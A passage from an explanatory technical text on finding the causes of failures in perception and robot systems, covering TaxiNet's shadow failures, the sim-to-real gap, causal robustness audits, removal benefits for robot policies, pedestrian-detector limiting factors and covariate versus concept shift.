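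When the researchers compared images from different hours, they noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, so it would explain both the hours and the weather in which TaxiNet struggled. Bright light could not be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day.

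But the height of the sun and the brightness of the scene also change during the afternoon, so the pattern alone did not show that shadows were the cause. The researchers kept the plane's position and the clear sky fixed, varied only the time of day, and ran the tests twice, the second time with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with shadows on, and the fluctuations disappeared with shadows off. The sun followed the same course in both series, so its position could explain the difference only through the shadows it casts. The setting removed all shadows, so the test does not isolate the plane's own shadow, but on an open runway that is the likely cause.

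The team also replaced the network's two estimates with the true values and reran the cases that had failed. The plane met the requirement every time, so the controller did not cause these failures. Removing the shadows and correcting the network's estimates each got rid of the irregular afternoon performance. As with the two pedestrian detectors in fog, it makes no sense to assign each a share of the failures, because the shadows were the triggering condition for a weakness in how the network responded to them.

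Nobody can switch off shadows at an airport. Boeing could keep such a system off the runway on sunny afternoons or improve the network, and the researchers tried the second option. They retrained it on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Varied images, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
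| Varied images, spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of two difficult stretches of runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on the varied images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, which shows that retraining could correct the weakness. It doesn't prove that the original training set had too few shadows, because the new sets changed the lighting, the weather and the positions all at once.

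The failures at the intersection were harder to fix. Even after training on extra images of it, TaxiNet typically strayed several metres from the line there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. The researchers also further trained the network with the 82% success rate on a set enlarged by 20%. Its success rate rose to 85% when the added images showed the whole range of conditions, but fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection. Adding training data for a condition can therefore make the system worse, even when that condition is known to cause failures.

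### Would the same thing happen outside the simulator?

If X-Plane draws shadows with harder edges than real ones, TaxiNet might fail in the simulator but work at a real airport. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this a false alarm in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. The opposite error is false confidence, when the simulator is easier than reality and hides a real failure. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, and only 61 measured it in more than one way, for example in both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. Even measuring the gap in more than one way does not establish which differences would change a test's result.

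Perception is especially hard to simulate. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners at several companies said a simulator can be good enough to test a car's planning but not its perception. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same scenarios in simulation, on a small real vehicle, and in mixtures of the two. Differences in the sensor data changed the vehicle's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. A simulated test of shadows therefore depends on simulated sensor data, the least trustworthy part of the simulator.

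Failures found in simulation often recur in physical tests. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 1,294 simulated encounters between a self-driving car and a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. The researchers repeated seven of them on a test track with a dummy. For the two encounters that had been unsafe in simulation, 5 of 8 track runs were unsafe, including one collision. For the five that had been safe, 14 of 15 runs were safe.

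But repeated runs of the same case varied widely. In one case, the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the dummy ranged from 2.06 metres, in the run that ended in a collision, to 6.19 metres. An engineer who ran that case once with a suspected cause and once without it could easily get a misleading answer by chance. Real-world tests need repetition, and at this track about 25 runs took eight people half a day, after another half-day of setting up.

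An easier check is to look for the failure in recorded data. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) search labelled real data for scenes that match a simulated failure, then test whether the failure persists on them. For TaxiNet, these scenes would be real runway images from clear afternoons, with the plane's shadow in view. If the network's estimates were accurate on them, the simulated shadow would be the more likely problem.

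### Estimating an effect from recordings

Recordings capture real light and weather, but nobody controlled either, so their effects are again confounded with those of other factors. One condition can also cause others. In dim light, a photographer or an automatic camera can use a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects; a wider aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus; or a higher ISO setting, which adds noise. The usual robustness test applies blur, noise and other corruptions to clean images one at a time, so it doesn't directly measure how a model performs when a camera produces all of these effects together at dusk.

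Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, start from the causes instead. The analyst draws a graph of how an image comes about, with a node for each relevant property of the environment (such as lighting), the sensor (such as exposure) and the processing (such as compression). Arrows run from each property to whatever it influences. The image leads to the network's prediction, and the prediction and the correct label together determine a score $M$, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average causal effect of changing a factor $V$ from $v$ to $\tilde v$ is:

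$$ACE_M(V: v\to\tilde v)=E[M\mid do(V=\tilde v)]-E[M\mid do(V=v)]$$

With this score, the effect is the change in accuracy. An effect of −0.05 means that setting $V$ to $\tilde v$ rather than $v$ in every image lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Next the analyst uses the graph to find the confounders, which form the adjustment set $W$. For the effect of exposure, $W$ has to include lighting, because lighting affects both the exposure and the image. For the effect of lighting, $W$ must not include exposure, because dim light harms the image partly by lengthening the exposure, and adjusting for exposure would leave that part of the effect out.

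Finally, the analyst fits a model $\hat\mu(w,v)$ that predicts the score from the adjustment set and the factor. Drenkow and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each recorded image, it makes one prediction with the factor at $\tilde v$ and one with the factor at $v$, and the average difference is the estimate:

$$\widehat{ACE}_M(V: v\to\tilde v)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w\in D}\left[\hat\mu(w,\tilde v)-\hat\mu(w,v)\right]$$

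The researchers checked how accurate such estimates are in cases where they could measure the true effect. They generated ten random graphs, each with five kinds of image corruption, such as blur, noise or reduced contrast, in which the severity of one corruption could influence the severity of another. For each graph, they corrupted 50,000 photographs accordingly, tested three image classifiers on them and estimated each corruption's effect on accuracy from these images alone. To measure the true effects, they then set each corruption to severity 0 and to severity 1, generated the images again and compared the classifiers' accuracy.

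A typical corruption lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 to 0.9 points, depending on the classifier. Some errors were larger; in one graph, the method estimated that Gaussian noise lowered a classifier's accuracy by 10.0 points, when the true drop was 12.9. The estimates are accurate enough to find the most damaging corruption, but not to rank two whose effects differ by about a point.

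The experiment also showed that a corruption's effect in isolation is a poor predictor of its effect in combination with others. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 by 29.1 points when it was the only corruption. In two of the graphs it lowered accuracy by only 7.0 and 12.4 points, probably because other corruptions had already caused many of the same errors. Reduced contrast lowered accuracy by 14.1 points alone but by 27.2 in one of the graphs.

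A small effect doesn't necessarily mean that a model works well, either. The researchers also audited networks that divide a picture into objects, using rendered scenes with varying light and camera settings. One of them, GENESISv2, was barely sensitive to any of the factors, but it performed so poorly under all of them that its performance had little room to drop.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

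The graph is an assumption, so Drenkow and colleagues tested what happens when it is wrong. Deleting up to four arrows increased the average error by at most 0.44 points, and adding up to four unnecessary ones had little effect. This is to be expected, because an extra arrow usually makes the analyst adjust for something harmless, while a missing one can hide a confounder. But all five factors stayed in the data throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a condition is missing altogether, which is a more serious danger in practice. Public image collections often lack camera settings, so the researchers had to use simulated images. A manufacturer that wants to audit its own recordings this way should store the exposure, aperture and ISO values with every frame.

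Even simulators leave some variables unrecorded. For example, CARLA, a popular driving simulator, does not record how many of the requested pedestrians actually appeared in a scene. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) partly address this problem in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* by using an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is unrelated to the unrecorded confounder.

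Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether longer camera exposures cause its cars to miss pedestrians, but has no record of how dark it was. It sends a random half of the cars a software update that lengthens exposures by 2 milliseconds. If those cars' miss rate is 1 percentage point higher than the others', each extra millisecond raises the rate by half a point. Darkness cannot explain the difference, since it was equally common, on average, in both halves. The calculation assumes that the miss rate rises in proportion to the added exposure time and that the update changed nothing else that affects detection, such as the noise filter.

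No adjustment can separate the effects of two conditions that always occur together. If every foggy recording was made at dawn and every clear one in the middle of the day, distinguishing the effect of fog from that of dim light requires new recordings, such as some made in fog at noon.

### Removing a condition from a single attempt

The average causal effect compares two settings of a condition, but the benefit to a whole fleet of removing the condition also depends on how often it occurs. Gansch and colleagues therefore divide the overall probability of failure by the probability that would remain if the condition were removed everywhere. In a second invented system, with two sensors, this ratio is 1.97 for occlusion. Dividing instead by the probability of failure in cases that happened to be free of occlusion would give 2.49. That overstates the benefit, because small objects and dense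 traffic make both occlusion and failure more likely.

Someone who is watching a robot fail has a narrower question, which is whether cleaning the lens or turning on a light would help this time. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, study it for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Let $r(c;s)$ be the probability of failure in scene $s$ under a set of conditions $c$, and let $c^{\setminus k}$ be the same set without condition $k$. The removal benefit of $k$ is the difference:

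$$\Delta_k(c;s)=r(c;s)-r(c^{\setminus k};s)$$

If a robot has a 70% risk of failure in fog and would have a 20% risk in the same scene without it, the removal benefit of the fog is 0.5.

Measuring this directly would take many runs from the same starting point, with and without the fog. That takes a lot of computation in simulation and is hard to arrange with a real robot, so the researchers trained a separate network to estimate it from one image and the instruction. An existing encoder, SigLIP, first turns the image into a list of features. The network uses these to compute two representations, one of the scene and one of the conditions. The conditions representation has a block of four numbers for each known condition, such as fog or blur. A final part of the network predicts the risk of failure from both representations. To "remove" fog, the researchers set the fog block to zero, leave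 everything else unchanged and predict the risk again. The drop in predicted risk is the estimated benefit of removing the fog.

This works only if zero means "no fog" and the scene representation does not also contain the fog. Several training objectives encourage this. One makes each block predict whether its condition is present, and another pulls the block towards zero when the condition is absent. A third compares the predicted risk after zeroing with the predicted risk in images that really lack the condition. Without this third objective, the average error for single conditions rose from 0.092 to 0.132. Other objectives are meant to remove traces of the conditions from the scene representation.

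A simpler network without this separation had an error of 0.416 on the same policy. Its failure predictor also received the image features, which contain traces of the fog, so changing the fog entry did not properly remove the fog's effect.

The researchers ran two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, through 2,500 simulated episodes each. The episodes covered six conditions: changed lighting, a changed table, a changed camera view, an added object, blur and fog. Some had none of these, and others had one, two or three. For comparison, three general-purpose vision-language models saw an example of a success and a failure under each condition and rated each condition's responsibility from 0 to 10. The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1. The average errors in the removal benefit were:

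| | OpenVLA, one condition | OpenVLA, several | π0.5, one condition | π0.5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.246 | 0.308 | 0.405 | 0.310 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.245 | 0.292 | 0.336 | 0.307 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the vision-language models, because a responsibility score is not a probability and the trained network had learned from about 1,500 episodes of the policy it was evaluating. A fairer measure is how much benefit is lost by removing the condition each method ranks first instead of the one whose removal would help most. For OpenVLA, the loss was 0.011 with the trained network and 0.098 with the best vision-language model. For π0.5, the losses were 0.005 and 0.026, so a general-purpose model would usually have picked a nearly optimal repair for that policy.

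The errors in the table are also weaker evidence about single attempts than they seem. The researchers compared each estimate with the difference between two average failure rates, pooled over all tasks and starting positions. They did not replay individual episodes with a condition removed. With about 20 test episodes for each combination of conditions, a failure rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so an error of 0.1 may be mostly noise in the benchmark.

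Some evidence suggests that the network does more than reproduce average failure rates. On the first frame of episodes with degraded images, it gave a failed attempt a higher risk than a successful one in 92% of pairs, compared with 86% for a table of those averages. Its estimate for fog also changed with the thickness of the fog in otherwise identical scenes. But with no condition present, its risk estimate on the first frame was no better than chance. These tests don't establish whether a failure on a single image can be attributed to a condition, which some researchers doubt.

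Sobolewski and colleagues also compared the SigLIP features of the input image with the features inside the robot policy itself. When they plotted both for the same failed OpenVLA episodes, the types of condition formed clearer clusters in the input features. Estimates from the input features were also at least as accurate. For π0.5 with a single condition, the error was 0.019 from the input features and 0.048 from the policy's own features. For OpenVLA the difference was small, 0.095 against 0.104. The method can therefore be used on a policy whose internals are inaccessible. The policy's features may still contain the information, since a two-dimensional plot can lose distinctions present in the full features.

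On a real robot arm, the team recorded 150 episodes of putting a cube in a bowl and trained a new network on them:

| Condition | Measured removal benefit | Estimate | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Added object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The agreement is striking but not fully independent, because the measured values include the episodes the network trained on. The fog and blur were digital effects applied to the camera's images, so clearing real fog or wiping a lens might not have the same benefit. The added object shows why detecting a condition isn't enough. It was plainly visible and almost harmless to this policy, yet GPT-5.6 Sol gave it a score of 0.35.

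### When either condition is enough

Removal benefits can be individually correct and still mislead. Suppose a robot faces both fog and blur, and its risk of failure is as follows:

| | Blur | No blur |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| No fog | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Removing only the fog lowers the risk of failure from 0.90 to 0.85, a benefit of 0.05. Removing only the blur lowers it to 0.80, a benefit of 0.10. Removing both lowers it to 0.10, a benefit of 0.80, so an operator who looked only at the two separate benefits would underestimate how much the conditions matter. Either condition alone makes the robot fail almost as often as both together, so removing one achieves little while the other remains. Once the blur is gone, removing the fog has a benefit of 0.70 instead of 0.05.

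When the lighting and the camera view changed together, correcting both helped OpenVLA much more than the sum of the separate benefits. The estimated benefit was 0.04 for correcting the lighting, 0.19 for correcting the view and 0.86 for correcting both, and the measured benefit of correcting both was 0.85. For π0.5, which was mainly sensitive to blur, the separate benefits were mostly additive.

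If the risk is high but removing any one condition has little benefit, an operator should check the effect of removing two together. Six conditions form only 15 pairs, and the trained network can evaluate them quickly by setting two blocks to zero instead of one. Real tests of all the pairs would take far more work, so it is reasonable to use the network to choose which pair to test.

The same pattern of high risk and low benefits can mean that the real cause isn't on the list. The network covers only conditions labelled in its training data. If glare on the lens causes the failures but was never labelled, it has no block to set to zero. Removing every known condition at once helps tell the two explanations apart. In the example with fog and blur, this lowers the risk to 0.10. If the risk stayed near 0.90, the operator should look for an unlisted condition, or consider that the policy may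 simply be bad at the task.

Here the learned removal is less reliable than a real one. After training, a simple classifier could still detect the conditions from the scene representation much better than chance, so setting the blocks to zero may not remove all of their influence. The SigLIP features can help flag an unfamiliar condition. When the researchers left one condition out of the reference data, a measure of how unusual each image looked rated an image with the new condition as more unusual than a familiar one 88% of the time. This only warns the operator that something is new, and she still has to remove it and run the robot again to find out whether it causes the failures.

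## Is the condition hard for any model, or badly learned by this one?

A controlled test can show that fog makes a detector miss pedestrians, but not whether a better detector would have found them. The misses have three possible explanations. If the fog removed so much detail that the image no longer contains the necessary information, the system needs another sensor or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). If the image still contains the information but the network saw too few foggy scenes in training, the training set needs more foggy images. If the training data included plenty of fog and this network learned it badly, it needs a different architecture or training method.

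To check whether a camera image contains enough information to detect a pedestrian, an engineer can show it to people at the resolution the model received. If they find the pedestrian, it does. If they don't, it probably doesn't, although a network might pick up differences in brightness too faint for the eye. A second sensor such as lidar can establish that a pedestrian was present even when human labellers can't see one. But a lidar detection shows only that the car could have found the person, not that the camera image was good enough.

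Retraining the same architecture with a larger share of foggy images tests whether fog was too rare in the original training data. The total number of images should stay the same, as it did when Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet, or any improvement might come from the extra data. If only the share of fog has changed and recall in fog rises, the original data contained too little fog for this network.

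To test for poor learning, the engineer can train a different architecture on the original data. If the new model performs well in fog, both the images and the training data were good enough. The engineer should also retrain the original architecture from new random starting weights, since a single training run can turn out badly by chance.

A success in any of these tests is more informative than a failure. If one detector reliably finds pedestrians in thick fog, the images must contain enough information to do so. Failure by ten detectors is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because all ten may have been trained on data with hardly any fog.

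### Twenty-one factors and six detectors

*Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic et al., 2022) was an early systematic attempt to tell hard conditions from rare ones. It took 17 factors from earlier research and added four new ones. Some factors describe pixel properties, such as brightness, contrast and how sharply a person's outline stands out from the background. Others describe the person's position and size in the image, or come from labels for things like fog, wet ground and lens flare.

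The researchers trained six detectors on a synthetic dataset of more than 200,000 street images. They trained five of the detectors further on CityPersons, a set of about 3,500 real street images. Four of the six only draw boxes around people, one also outlines each person's pixels, and one also marks points on the body. They evaluated the detectors on pedestrians within 50 metres of the camera.

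For each factor, the team plotted performance against the factor's value, alongside a histogram of how often each value occurred. They used recall for factors that belong to one person, such as distance. For factors that belong to the whole image, such as fog, they also used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. They counted a factor as performance-limiting only if performance depended on it and this dependence did not follow the histogram, because if recall was low just where examples were scarce, scarcity might be the reason.

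*Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a thesis by one of the co-authors, describes the individual graphs. Detection performance dropped by 50% for people with the faintest outlines, such as someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building. Faint outlines were very common in the training data, so rarity is a poor explanation for the drop. Images with lens flare were too scarce to draw any conclusion from the graph.

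Nine factors met the paper's rule: occlusion, distance, the person's height in the image, crowding, fog, wet ground, and three measures of image edges. Occlusion had the strongest effect. Smajić reports that performance in the synthetic images fell noticeably once more than 40% of a person was hidden and collapsed beyond 90%. The densest fog reduced performance by over half.

For the other 12 factors, Bayzidi and colleagues recommend adding training examples until each factor's values are about equally common, then testing again. Until someone does this, it remains undecided whether those factors are harmless.

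### Why the detectors may agree

The rule deals only with rarity. A factor that meets it could still be hard because the images lack information or because all six networks learned it badly. Bayzidi and colleagues found that the limiting factors had similar effects on detectors with different architectures and tasks, which might suggest the difficulty lies in the images.

But these six detectors have a lot in common. They all learned from the same synthetic images, and they all use a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, pretrained on the same collection of photographs. Three are versions of one design with different outputs. The real images don't provide an independent check either, because the detectors tested on them started from the weights learned on the synthetic ones.

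The histograms can also hide gaps in the training data because each covers only one factor. Fog and distant pedestrians may both be common while distant pedestrians in fog are rare. The gap is more direct for occlusion. Smajić reports that training for nearly all the detectors excluded people who were more than 95% hidden, had fewer than 50 visible pixels or stood more than 75 metres away. The results beyond 90% occlusion, where performance collapses, therefore include cases that most of the detectors were never trained to detect.

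They were left out because the simulator labels every pedestrian, including some so far away that even a human would struggle to find them all. This hints that the images lack the necessary information in extreme cases, but neither work measured how well humans do. A human baseline at each level of occlusion would show where the images no longer contain enough information.

The choice of factors was also partly a matter of judgement. Correlation coefficients miss relationships that rise and then fall, so the researchers inspected the graphs by eye and set no numerical threshold for how large a drop had to be. The thesis covers the same detectors, datasets and factors, but it accepts 16 of the factors while the paper accepts nine. It ranks entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels around a person are, among the four most severe, whereas the paper excludes it. The thesis's different scoring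 method may explain some of this disagreement.

The thesis also accepts the aspect ratio of the box around a person, although it attributes poor performance at unusual ratios at least partly to a lack of training examples. Under the paper's rule, that lack is a reason to exclude the condition. The network described by Padusinski and colleagues had the same problem with people who stoop.

Conditions that affect some detectors more than others are more useful. When the edge of the image cut off part of a pedestrian, performance fell by about 20% for detectors that find and classify people in one step, but by 10% for those that first propose regions and then examine them. At least part of the larger loss was therefore avoidable with the same kind of images and the same backbone.

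Even a disagreement between detectors can have more than one explanation. On the real images, the FCOS detector handled people with few visible pixels far better than the others did. Its architecture could explain this, but so could its training data, because FCOS was the only detector whose synthetic training had included people with fewer than 50 visible pixels.

Bayzidi and colleagues also argue that nobody can separate the factors on a single image. The same picture can have high contrast in the sun and low contrast in the shade, and a person in it can be both crowded and partly hidden. They therefore evaluate each factor over the whole dataset. Their argument is convincing for a recording, which provides only one outcome under one set of conditions, but weaker for a simulator, where an engineer can remove the occlusion and rerun the scene. Using the whole dataset also doesn't separate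 factors that occur together. Distant people are also shorter in the image, so two of the nine factors may largely describe the same difficulty.

### Ten robot policies and seven kinds of change

Robot researchers have since made a similar comparison with more models. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten robot policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. They changed one of seven things at a time and measured how far each policy's success rate fell:

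| What changed | Smallest loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | 44.9 (UniVLA) | 87.6 (π0) |
| Camera viewpoint | 19.1 (π0-fast) | 90.9 (UniVLA) |
| Object layout | 15.2 (π0-fast) | 60.9 (UniVLA) |
| Wording of the instruction | 14.0 (OpenVLA-OFT_m) | 49.7 (OpenVLA) |
| Sensor noise | 9.7 (π0-fast) | 70.3 (Nora) |
| Lighting | 6.0 (OpenVLA-OFT_m) | 72.1 (OpenVLA) |
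| Background | 2.8 (OpenVLA-OFT_w) | 64.6 (WorldVLA) |

A new starting pose badly hurt every policy, while new lighting and backgrounds badly hurt only some. OpenVLA-OFT_m lost just 6 points under the new lighting, so the altered scenes must still have contained most of the information a robot needs. OpenVLA's loss of 72 points must therefore come from something about OpenVLA.

OpenVLA's cameras may be the cause. It sees the scene only from a fixed outside viewpoint, while several of the other models also have a camera on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues tested one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, with and without a wrist camera. After the outside camera moved, the policy succeeded 59.7% of the time with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. Under new lighting, the figures were 85.8% and 68.2%. They also replaced the outside view with a black image. Three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded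 in 43% to 67% of attempts, but they almost never succeeded when both views were black. The wrist camera thus supplied information that the outside camera had lost or that the policy could no longer use from the outside view.

Small losses also need checking, because a condition can seem harmless when it affects an input that the model ignores. Rewording the instructions caused the second-smallest average loss, but not because the policies understood language well. When the researchers removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still picked up the original one.

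Comparing one row of the table with another is also risky. The camera could move by up to 75 degrees around the scene, and a smaller shift would have made viewpoint look less important. *RoboSeed* (2026), which evaluates another policy on the benchmark, warns that its categories differ in difficulty and composition, so comparing them does not establish causes. Comparing policies within one row avoids this problem.

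As with the pedestrian detectors, the policies are not independent. Five of the ten are OpenVLA or descendants of it, and all ten were trained on similar LIBERO demonstrations. A new starting pose hurt the performance of all ten, which could mean that the pose makes the task inherently harder or that their training data all had the same gap.

### More varied demonstrations

Fei and colleagues then retrained OpenVLA-OFT_m on over 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, instructions, noise and extra objects. Its success rate when the camera was moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The inputs had therefore contained enough information, but the policy had lacked suitable training. Because the new dataset was also much larger than the original, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety.

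Retraining raised success with a new starting pose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, but the new demonstrations did not vary the starting pose. The researchers had made them by replaying the original robot movements in altered scenes and keeping the attempts that succeeded. The small gain therefore doesn't show that new starting poses are inherently hard, because retraining did not test whether more varied starting poses would help.

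An earlier study had already linked the difficulty of some conditions to how much they had varied in the training data. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested a real robot that picked up objects from a cabinet top. It succeeded 91.7% of the time in familiar surroundings and nearly as often with new backgrounds:

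| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Surrounding objects | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 45.8% |

The training data contained over 115,000 demonstrations, all with the robot's head, which holds the cameras, in the same pose. Backgrounds varied a lot. Table texture was also among the most varied factors, yet new textures were hard, so variety in the data does not explain the whole ranking. In the researchers' simulator, where the training data lacked this extra variety of backgrounds, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or surrounding objects. This reversal of the real-robot order suggests that part of a condition's apparent difficulty comes from the training data, though the real-robot rates are noisy, with only 12 trials per setting.

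The simulated tests provide better evidence. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of training environments from 5 to 100, the largest gap between success rates in familiar and changed surroundings shrank from 40 percentage points to less than 10. The total number of demonstrations for each task stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety rather than more data.

The two studies disagree about how much combined changes reduce performance. Suppose one change alone leaves a policy with 80% of its normal success rate and another leaves it with 50%. If their effects were independent, both together would leave 40%. Xie and colleagues found that most pairs were about as hard as the harder change alone, which would mean 50% in this example. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues found that pairs were consistently worse than independence predicts, which would mean less than 40%.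 The studies used different policies and changes, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Until it is resolved, a team that has trained a policy on varied cameras and varied lighting separately should still test the two together.

### Different policies, similar demonstrations

A new starting pose is not hard for every model. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. After training on LIBERO's official demonstrations, the model succeeded 96.2% of the time from altered starting poses, while all ten earlier policies had failed badly under the same kind of change. The official demonstrations were evidently enough for this model to handle new poses. It had more trouble with new viewpoints and large changes in layout, though retraining OpenVLA-OFT_m had already shown that more varied data can help with viewpoint.

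One possible reason policies have trouble with altered starting poses is how they represent movement. Many give commands in fixed room coordinates, so the same maneuver, such as approaching a cup from the left, can require quite different numbers when the arm starts elsewhere. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports a policy that instead uses a coordinate frame based on its observations. Its largest improvements came with altered starting poses and camera viewpoints, as this explanation predicts. *Robust-WAM* (2026) changed what a policy learns to predict about the future, and its explanation does not involve action coordinates. Success rose by 18.9 points under sensor noise and 12.4 points with a moved camera, but did not improve with altered starting poses, the only condition without a gain.

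None of these results quite comes from training different architectures on the same data. Robot policies usually start from a model pretrained on huge collections of images, text or video, so two policies trained on identical LIBERO demonstrations may still differ in their pretraining. π0.5 succeeds from 77.5% of altered starting poses and its predecessor π0 from 6.0%, but architecture and pretraining data could both be responsible for the difference.

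*Faster-WAM* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It uses the same pretrained video model as an earlier policy, Fast-WAM, and the two perform similarly on the standard LIBERO tasks. Across the seven kinds of change, Faster-WAM succeeded 78.3% of the time and Fast-WAM 51.5%. Faster-WAM did better in all seven categories, which is good evidence that design affects robustness even when the pretrained model is the same. But the Fast-WAM figures come from other publications, so differences in training or testing may account for some of the gap.

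The benefit of a new design can also depend on the pretrained model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a design called JAM with two such models, Ovis-U1 and Wan, on the same 1,506 tasks as their baselines. With Ovis-U1, JAM succeeded on 71 moved-camera tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on only 9 that JAM failed. With Wan, the counts were almost equal, at 31 and 28. When the starting pose was altered instead, JAM clearly helped with Wan (45 against 10) but not with Ovis-U1. Each policy attempted each task only once, so chance could easily explain the difference between 31 and 28, but not the difference between 71 and 9. An engineer who had tried JAM only with Wan might have concluded that a moved camera was hard for any model.

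## When performance drops in a new setting, which change caused the drop?

A team with one deployed model can't always compare it with others. The model worked well where it was developed but works worse in a new setting, and many conditions differ between the two.

Suppose a network decides whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. It is wrong for 7% of images in the city where its makers trained and tested it, and for 21% in a second city. Researchers call the first setting the source and the second the target. Night scenes make up 20% of the source images and 60% of the target images. The labelling rule also differs, because only the second city's labellers count cyclists as pedestrians.

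The weights are the same in both cities, so the entire 14-point increase comes from the change of setting. But the weights determine how much each change hurts performance. A network that worked equally well by day and by night would not do worse because of the extra night images alone, so any division of the 14 points among the changes holds only for this network.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

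Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, such as the extra night images, while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Concept shift is a change in that relation, such as the new rule for cyclists. The correct answer for an image that shows only a cyclist was "no" in the first city and is "yes" in the second.

Cyclists are more common at night in both cities, so the new rule makes more of the network's answers wrong at night:

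| Error rate | Day images | Night images |
|---|---|---|
| Old labelling rule | 5% | 15% |
| New labelling rule | 9% | 29% |

Averaging these rates over each city's mix of day and night gives four figures:

| Average error rate | 20% night images | 60% night images |
|---|---|---|
| Old labelling rule | 7% | 11% |
| New labelling rule | 13% | 21% |

The general formula needs a loss, a number that scores each answer, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $Z_0(x)$ be the expected loss on input $x$ under the source's relation between inputs and answers, and $Z_1(x)$ the expected loss under the target's. $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the source's and the target's inputs. The increase in loss is $E_1[Z_1]-E_0[Z_0]$. Subtracting and adding $E_1[Z_0]$ splits it in two, as Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, show:

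$$E_1[Z_1]-E_0[Z_0]=\big(E_1[Z_0]-E_0[Z_0]\big)+\big(E_1[Z_1]-E_1[Z_0]\big)$$

The first bracket is the change in error due to covariate shift, and the second is the change due to concept shift. In the example, $E_1[Z_0]$ is 11%, so covariate shift accounts for 4 points and concept shift for 10. The 11% is the error rate on the second city's images under the first city's rule. Nobody observed this rate in either city, so the analyst has to estimate it.

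As with the two pedestrian detectors in fog, how much of the drop each change accounts for depends on which change is made first. If the labelling rule changes first, it accounts for 6 points and the extra night images account for 8. The order matters because the new rule lowers performance more when more of the images were taken at night.

Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what the model receives as input. Suppose a model predicts from a robot arm's joint angles whether a grasp will succeed, and someone fits smoother pads to the gripper. Grasps at the same angles now succeed less often, which is a concept shift. If the model also received the pads' friction as an input, the same change would be a covariate shift. An operating condition that nobody recorded can therefore look like a change in the relation between input and answer.

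### From a causal graph to shares of the drop

Two categories are too coarse when lighting, camera settings and labelling have all changed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop among as many changes as the analyst can draw in a causal graph. The graph has the same form as the one that Drenkow and colleagues use for images. Each variable in it has a mechanism, the rule that produces it from its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it. The probability of a complete example is a product with one factor per mechanism:

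$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid\text{parents}(x_i))$$

These factors are the possible causes of the drop. If the second city is darker, its cameras will use longer exposures. But if they still choose the same exposure for a given amount of light, the exposure mechanism hasn't changed, and none of the drop is attributed to it. An analyst who compared only the average exposures in the two cities would have suspected the cameras.

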